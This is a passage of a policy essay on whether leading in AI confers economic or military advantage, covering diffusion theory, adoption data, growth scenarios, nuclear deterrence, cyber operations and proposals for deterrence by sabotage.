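The theories also differ on when the gains arrive. A monopoly is most profitable soon after the invention, before others copy it. Ding expects most of the gains to arrive over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work and train people to use the technology. Someone who believes the leading-sector theory will want to fund elite research and keep it secret, whereas Ding would prefer to train many ordinary engineers.

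### Britain, Germany and Japan

Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions. In Britain, inventors built the first spinning machines in the 1760s, but productivity and industrial output did not rise sharply until decades later, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024). If an early monopoly in cotton had caused Britain's rise, the gains should have come sooner. Ding credits the slow spread of machinery and factories through many industries, and the large number of mechanics who could build and repair the machines. Some of them learned at night lectures held by mechanics' institutes.

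His second case runs from 1870 to 1914. Germany had brilliant chemists and the leading chemical industry, yet the United States became the most productive economy. American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans. Ding concludes that a country can lead in science and in a prominent new industry without leading in productivity.

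Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector theory's prediction failed there. In the 1980s Japanese companies excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American companies used computers across more of the economy, especially in services, and could hire from a much larger pool of software engineers.

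The critics' best objections are about causation and hindsight. David Kang argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, and that its economy grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019 because its governments avoided reform. Ding replies that Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but it doesn't show that slow computerisation held it back.

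Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding judges whether a training system was good by whether diffusion followed. Daniel Drezner adds that the theory does little to help a government that cannot tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Drezner's criticism is fair, but it is a weak reason to ignore the theory for AI, which already appears general-purpose because programmers, doctors and lawyers use it.

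Ding's claims are narrower than some of his admirers suggest. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book tries to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise if technology was the driving force, not the whole rise. In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) accepted that being first may matter more for military power and for control of supply chains.

### How widely each country uses AI

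Estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2026 range from a quarter to more than half. The Census Bureau asks a very large sample of employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. By early October, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is higher among companies with at least 250 employees, at 40.7%, according to a chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

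Other surveys use looser definitions or less typical businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of the business customers of Ramp, a financial technology company, paid for an AI product in September, but these customers are not a random sample of businesses. In a survey across 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. However, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

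The Chinese figures mostly count people. By the end of June 2026, China had more than 700 million users of generative AI, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). About three-quarters of them used it to answer questions. People opened AI office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026). But the total counts a student asking a chatbot about homework the same as a factory that has redesigned its production line, so these figures don't show which country's businesses have made more use of AI.

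China's "AI Plus" policy is close to what Ding's theory recommends, since it sets targets for using AI rather than for inventing the best model. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake. This matters for AI Plus because an official who has to reach a 90% target can count devices that nobody uses much.

China has a clearer lead in factory automation. Its manufacturers installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American manufacturers installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. Still, factories that already have robots and the technicians to maintain them are probably better placed to add AI.

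Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, lists other Chinese advantages. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. In China, 84% of people say they are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Yet Wang has become less confident in China over the past year, partly because of weak consumer spending and high unemployment. When consumers spend less, companies have less reason to invest in new methods.

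Chinese policy can also hinder adoption. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, reports that the government is encouraging schools to train students to use AI, the kind of investment Ding favours, but has also pressed employers to slow job losses. An employer that can't reduce its staff gains less from automating their work. Ding judged the United States better placed to spread AI because its computer engineers are distributed more widely across the economy. The 2026 figures don't clearly overturn that judgement, though the robot figures are a reason to doubt it for manufacturing.

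### Effects on productivity so far

Most companies that use AI have yet to notice much effect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 95.7% of American businesses in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26 said AI had no effect on their number of employees.

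Ding's theory predicts a delay like this. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came in the following decade. But the surveys would look the same at this stage if AI were never going to raise productivity much, so they are weak evidence for Ding's theory. Most of them also predate this year's best agents.

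The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. A gain of that size across the whole American economy would be worth more than $400 billion a year.

### When a better model earns more

The best evidence for the leading-sector theory is the revenue of the leading laboratories, which suggests that being ahead brings in customers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported from a securities filing. Chinese developers earn far less. MiniMax, one of the better known, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to its Hong Kong listing prospectus.

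It may not bring in monopoly profits, however. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for compute. At that quarter's pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, about a sixth of what users would gain if the executives' forecast held for the whole economy. Adding OpenAI and Google would narrow the gap, but users normally gain more than inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

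Competition from slightly older models is one reason. At the rates that Roodman and Bye estimated, the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 4.5 to 12 in seven months. So a job that cost $1 when the first American model could do it may cost 8 to 22 cents by the time a Chinese model can. Customers who need no more ability than that have little reason to pay for the newest model.

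Whether the newest model is worth its price depends mostly on what a mistake costs. Suppose it completes a task correctly 95% of the time and charges $1, while an older model is right 85% of the time and charges 10 cents. The newer model prevents one failure in every ten tasks and costs 90 cents more per task, so it is worth using only if a failure costs more than $9. A bad email summary costs almost nothing to redo, but if missing a clause in a contract costs $10,000, the newer model saves about $1,000 per contract on average.

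Long tasks also favour the better model, because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of jobs, while one at 97% finishes 54%. In contests such as lawsuits or the pursuit of a patent, being slightly better than the opponent can decide the outcome. If the older model cannot do a job at all, its low price is irrelevant. But customers can often choose between several American companies, which limits how much any of them can charge.

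Cheap Chinese models have won a large share of the market for less demanding work. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that the top six models on a mainstream global usage ranking were all Chinese. Rankings like this usually count the tokens that customers buy through a particular marketplace, so they omit most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. They also count cheap and expensive tokens equally, so one country can lead in tokens while another leads in revenue.

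If an American hospital saves money by running Qwen, the leading-sector theory implies a loss for the United States because an American developer loses a sale, while Ding's theory implies mostly a gain because the hospital becomes more productive. Wei and Solingen reasonably ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks. The hospital can keep the model it has downloaded, but Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing newer ones.

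On either theory, the delay from a disclosure law would matter little. Alexander's cost estimate for such a law implies a delay of four and a half days. Even if Anthropic earned nothing during those days, it would lose about $830 million, or 1.2% of a year's revenue. The real loss would be far smaller because customers would keep paying for the previous model.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

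All of this assumes that economic growth will work roughly as it does now, even with AI. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson drops that assumption and asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He describes his answer as speculative.

A country can build factories quickly but can't quickly produce more workers. Davidson argues that if AI could do all mental work and robots all physical work, the country could add workers as quickly as factories. It would spend part of its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more AI and robots. The larger the economy became, the faster it would grow. In the simplest version, the growth rate is a constant *k* times output *Y*, so an economy that starts at *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)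 after *t* years.

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year. Everyone else forms a single trading bloc, which starts with the other 40% and, because it is smaller, grows at 4% a year. Neither side copies the other.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
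| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both had grown at the same constant rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60%. By the last row, the leader's output is doubling every six weeks. Under the formula, output becomes infinite two months later, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

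Trade makes it harder for the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow as a unit, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the others could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

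Physical bottlenecks are a bigger problem than Davidson's essay sometimes suggests. No country can make advanced chips alone, so one that stopped trading would have to recreate the work of suppliers such as ASML. Davidson replies that even if output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the loss would soon be unimportant in an economy that doubled every year. That is true only if the country could still make enough chips and robots to start growing that quickly.

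The speed of construction also determines how much a short lead is worth. Davidson estimated that the stock of machines and factories would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, a seven-month head start would give the United States 1.5 times the stock it would otherwise have. Chinese factories already produce about 1.6 times as much as American ones, measured by value added, so the head start wouldn't quite close the gap in manufacturing. For a seven-month lead to produce a tenfold advantage, the stock would have to double every two months. Davidson later said that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

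He finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and he expects AI companies to help them do it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. For example, German workers would use an American system to learn how to build better robots in a German factory. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. With a capable Chinese open-weight model, the factory might not need the American company.

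A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would stop once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets or be available to spy. On this view, even a small country with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good point about research secrets, but it is weaker for products, since a buyer can take a robot apart. And if software stopped improving while the factories were still multiplying, rivals would get equally good AI with years left to build factories of their own.

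Politics could also stop the process. To keep its technology at home, Washington would have to block profitable sales, accept slower growth and exclude friendly democracies, while Chinese companies took the abandoned customers. Members of a bloc might also fear that a majority of them would later exclude the rest. A rival facing economic irrelevance might resort to force, a possibility that Davidson deliberately leaves out. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent imitation. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries.

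Even then the lead might be temporary, because followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead could keep that share even after others matched its technology.

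### Telling the two cases apart

Growth statistics alone would give little warning. In the example above, the leader's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first ten years. Several other things would probably change earlier.

| What to watch | If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology | If one country is starting to outgrow the others |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises for some years, then settles | Keeps accelerating |
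| Robots and factories | Take years to double in number | Double within a year, then within months |
| The best models | Developers sell them widely | Developers keep them to run their own research and production |
| Models a few months old | Do most routine work cheaply | Lose customers at almost any price |
| Copying a new product | Takes rivals about as long as now | Takes rivals longer each year |
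| Sales to friendly countries | Governments mostly allow them | Governments block them despite the lost income |

In late 2026, nearly all the evidence points to the ordinary case. Few companies report any gain in productivity, American developers compete to sell their models abroad, and cheap Chinese models have many customers. A partial exception is that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If they are withholding them because they are unsafe, that is weak evidence of economic dominance. The evidence would be much stronger if a company stopped selling its best models and began using them to design and build its own factories.

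## From an AI lead to military advantage

An AI model makes an army stronger only after the army has built equipment around it and learned to fight with it. Suppose an American company trains a model that can direct a swarm of drones better than any human operator. The Pentagon still has to find the money and sign a contract. Security staff must test the software, and engineers must connect it to radios and weapons, some of them decades old. Factories must build the drones. Units must train with them, and commanders must agree on a doctrine for how to fight with the swarm.

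The political scientist James Fearon stresses these steps in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the think tank RAND. AI can help with the designs and the code, but a new weapon also takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't tell one another everything they know. Fearon doubts that AI can solve that problem. He suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI models.

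### Why inventors often lose their edge

Britain had the first aircraft carriers, at the end of the First World War, but the Royal Navy used their aircraft largely to support its battleships. The Japanese and American navies learned to group carriers together and strike with the aircraft themselves, and by 1942 both had overtaken Britain. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, examined this case in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* and argued that adopting a new way of fighting requires both money and organisational change. Established militaries can often find the money, but change is harder for them because the officers in charge built their careers on the old methods.

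In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reached a conclusion more favourable to the leader. Germany had its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's revolutionary battleship of 1906, within about three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's J-20 did not follow until 2017, and the Gillis judged it inferior. They argue that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of large teams, which a spy cannot get by stealing blueprints.

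Both accounts may be right about different parts of an AI weapon. A Chinese unit can download a capable model for free, so the software spreads quickly and the hard part is reorganising the unit to use it. A quiet submarine or a satellite network that the model helps to run is as hard to copy as the Gillis say. A country that already leads in such hardware could gain more from the same model, but its hardware lead predates the model, and a safety test that delayed the model by a few weeks would not endanger that lead. China, whose companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, has the advantage in producing simple weapons in large numbers.

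### How far the two armed forces have got

American military staff have taken up chatbots quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By late September it had attracted more than two million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). But only about half a million people were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

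The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. It combines satellite images and other intelligence to help commanders find and choose targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

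New models take time to reach these users. The Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. According to Graham, the same AI chief has dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". That description may fit a long halt better than disclosure laws, which probably delay models by days or weeks, while the Pentagon's own testing took months.

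Drones show how slowly the later steps can go. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth put one manager in charge of the Pentagon's unmanned systems portfolio (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine buying drones with using them in operations, so that soldiers and engineers could adapt designs together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, also reported that each military department would create new career paths for drone specialists. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

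*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach "initial operational capability". A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but the memo says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Even if the command meets that deadline, a year will have passed since Hegseth announced it. Five months before the deadline, a country seven months behind in AI would already have matched the models that existed at the time of the announcement.

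Hegseth took the name of the project that is setting up the command from the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

The Chinese armed forces publish much less about the AI they use. Their official goal since 2019 has been "intelligentised" warfare, which puts AI at the centre of planning and fighting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The centre later examined nearly 3,000 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry. In 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. This evidence shows what the armed forces want and buy, but not how well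 their units use it. Chinese officers have also had little chance to learn this in combat, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

War can shorten all these steps. Ukrainian and Russian units have often changed their drones within weeks to get around each other's jamming. A country already at war has factories running and soldiers reporting what works, so a few months' lead in AI would be worth more to it than to a country at peace.

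### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. No AI model is nearly as destructive as those bombs were, and that four-year lead was far longer than any recent American lead in AI. Yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

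One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that they had nine in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was ready to drop, because each took 39 men more than two days to assemble. The bombs weighed about five tons each, and only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in New Mexico. To reach many Soviet targets, the crews would have needed bases overseas.

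American planners also doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent Soviet troops from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, so the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe much as the bomb threatened Moscow.

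President Truman was unwilling to use the nuclear monopoly for conquest in any case. He told advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union while it still had no bomb of its own, but Truman rejected preventive war.

He also had less time than he thought. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given Moscow the design. The United States had about 300 bombs by mid-1950 and was only just acquiring a large arsenal when it lost the monopoly, so converting its lead into military advantage took longer than the lead lasted.

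The US nuclear monopoly may still have been valuable, though it gave the United States much less than domination. It probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about attacking Western Europe, and it reassured countries that later joined NATO.

An AI lead would in some ways be easier to use than the American atomic monopoly of the 1940s. Anyone with enough chips can copy a finished model thousands of times, whereas the Americans had to make plutonium for each bomb. AI could also help design and produce the weapons it controls. A leader who would never bomb a city might order a cyberattack that killed nobody and was hard to trace. In other ways, an AI lead would be weaker. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1948, whereas China has its own nuclear weapons and AI models about seven months behind the American ones.

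### What a disarming attack would require

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

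An American AI lead would therefore not let Washington conquer China, or dictate to it on matters of survival, unless it also removed China's ability to retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to remove that capability. An attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons at once, shoot down any that were launched, or disable the systems that carry the launch order. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable.

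Destroying every weapon is hard because even a near-perfect chance of destroying each one isn't enough. The table shows the chance that no weapon survives, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

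Real strikes would not fail independently. If one fault in the attacker's software would make many strikes fail together, the chance that every strike succeeds is higher than the table shows, but a failure would leave more weapons intact.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint sounds with magnetic readings and satellite images of surface wakes. The submarine's owner could respond by jamming sensors or using decoys that play recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal for the attacker. The US Navy did track Soviet submarines quite well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits,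 but even then it could not have counted on sinking them all.

Mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at picking trucks out of satellite images. The attacker also needs fewer warheads to cover a smaller search area. But the defender can cheaply build dummy trucks, hang netting over roads and drive the real launchers faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

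A missile defence system would have to stop hundreds of warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but the decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even against a perfect missile shield, a country could deliver its bombs another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

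Attacks on command systems are harder to assess, because outsiders don't know how secure the networks are. The American system has more than 150 parts. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground that even a direct nuclear hit might not reach. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered test might look like the start of a war. Cutting off the capital may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not answer.

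A president would also have to trust the AI system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe one that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. No test short of nuclear war could show that the report was right.

### The case that AI could undo deterrence

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks nuclear arsenals have been protected because countering them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford radar and laser satellites to spot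 submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also build missiles accurate enough to use very small warheads. He thinks an attack with these missiles might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a political leader more willing to order it.

His figures do not support this conclusion. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he predicts only a tenfold fall, which would leave it as expensive as the missile. He supports the prediction with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require manufacturing costs to drop by 70% to 80%.

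Pimpale replies in part that the prices of bought components include research costs too. A device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. This is a good point about products made in small numbers, but a country that built tens of thousands of interceptors would already be dividing its research costs among them, so AI would save it less on each one.

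Speed matters more than these sums. A rival would see thousands of new satellites going up and could start building decoys and submarines long before all the satellites were in place. If an intelligence explosion let the leader design and build everything within months, the rival might not have time to respond. Lalwani concedes that such a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Fearon is less willing to concede this, because anyone who assumes AI can do anything physics permits can invent a threat that no one could counter. He instead names some limits on AI, such as that if a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, AI can't know the plan until the order goes out.

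The sceptics have a much stronger case if AI improves at anything like today's pace, because a country would need near-perfect success on its first attempt against an opponent with years to prepare. Their argument is weaker for a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, though nobody has any evidence about that scenario.

Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect all of a country's interests. Fearon accepts that better targeting and drones could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent would not risk destruction to keep. China might use AI to knock out American bases and ships at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since an attacker has to cross open ground or water under fire. But the side that gets the new targeting system first might move before the other has dispersed its forces. An AI lead could therefore decide a war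 over Taiwan without giving the winner any power over Beijing or Washington.

A lead can make the leader less safe. Horowitz expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems than countries that don't. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If Beijing feared an American first strike, it might automate its warning system to save time, leaving no officer to make that judgment.

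### Cyber power

AI already gives a country more of an advantage in cyber operations than in most other kinds of conflict, because software doesn't need a factory. Two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. A few months of progress can take models from always failing at a task like this to always succeeding.

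Nobody was defending the network, as in the institute's earlier tests. This time, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Military networks have defenders, and the most sensitive networks are not connected to the internet.

Codebreaking could produce a longer-lasting advantage. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. The request suggests that American officials think such discoveries have military value, or would be dangerous if others obtained them.

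A country that could secretly read its rival's messages would know where the rival's forces were going and how much its leaders would concede in a crisis. It could also decode messages its spies had recorded years earlier. British and American codebreakers had a similar advantage in the Second World War. It shortened the war, but the Allies still needed armies to win, and they had to hide their success so that Germany would not change its codes. Today's most important military messages may remain unreadable. Fearon mentions printed tables of random codes held only by the sender and receiver. If the two use each code only once and keep the tables secret, no amount of computing power can break the message.

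Cyberattacks have a similar weakness, because the victim may find and repair the flaw after one use. A leader with better AI can also repair its own systems as well as attack others. Fearon thinks that if both sides can break into each other's networks, generals on both sides may lose confidence that a complicated attack will work, which would make war slightly less likely. If only one side can do it, that side could temporarily blind its opponent's forces and fight a conventional battle with a large advantage. The opponent's nuclear weapons would still limit how far the attacker could go.

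### Preventive war

A country that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI has a reason to attack before the AI is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of racing, especially if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to use its AI for domination. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, lists missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage of power supplies and the assassination of researchers as ways to attack without sending an army.

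Past preventive attacks on weapons programmes have mostly hit countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and American and Israeli malware later damaged Iranian centrifuges. American officials discussed an attack on China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. China and the United States now both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might frighten a government more than those missiles did.

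China may prefer not to attack even if it is losing the race. Mueller suggests it could let the Americans make the discoveries, then steal the results and try to put them to use faster. This would be a sensible plan if Horowitz is right about inventors, and attacking American laboratories would spoil it.

What each government does depends in large part on what it believes a lead is worth. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists as its first premise that Beijing expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Either Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power would end. If Chinese leaders instead agree with Fearon that their nuclear arsenal will protect them, they have much less reason to strike. American politicians who describe AI as a race for domination give Beijing a reason to believe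 that an American lead would be disastrous for China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could create stability. They compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, a line quoted in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Because no great power would quietly accept such a rival, they argued, any country seeking AI dominance should expect others to sabotage its project, and that expectation should deter it.

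They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start by spying and covertly interfering with a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's computers or power supply more openly, and finally bomb the building. The three authors recommended that governments agree on these steps in advance and build large data centres away from cities, to make an attack less likely to kill civilians and start a wider war.

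One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that sabotage can benefit the attacker even if the victim retaliates in kind, while a nuclear first strike is pointless if the victim can still do so. In a commentary on the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something worse than damage to Chinese laboratories, and Beijing might not believe that Washington would start a larger war over a broken data centre. The saboteur might also hope to remain anonymous.

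Sabotage may also not work well enough to deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that governments could see a rival's progress clearly or count on stopping it in time. American computing power is spread across many sites. A training run ten times the size of California's threshold would use about a fiftieth of that computing power for four months, so a company that lost one data centre could probably continue elsewhere. The saboteur would have to corrupt the model itself or attack repeatedly.

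The proposal is partly right about a long lead. If the United States were about to gain lasting control over China, Beijing would have strong reason to interfere, and an American government that planned to win should expect this. Washington could guard its laboratories more heavily, which Mueller says would be expensive and might slow research. It could also try to reassure Beijing. Mueller mentions deliberately leaving some American data centres open to attack so that China would not feel it had to strike early, but a government that believed in winning the race would find that very hard to accept.
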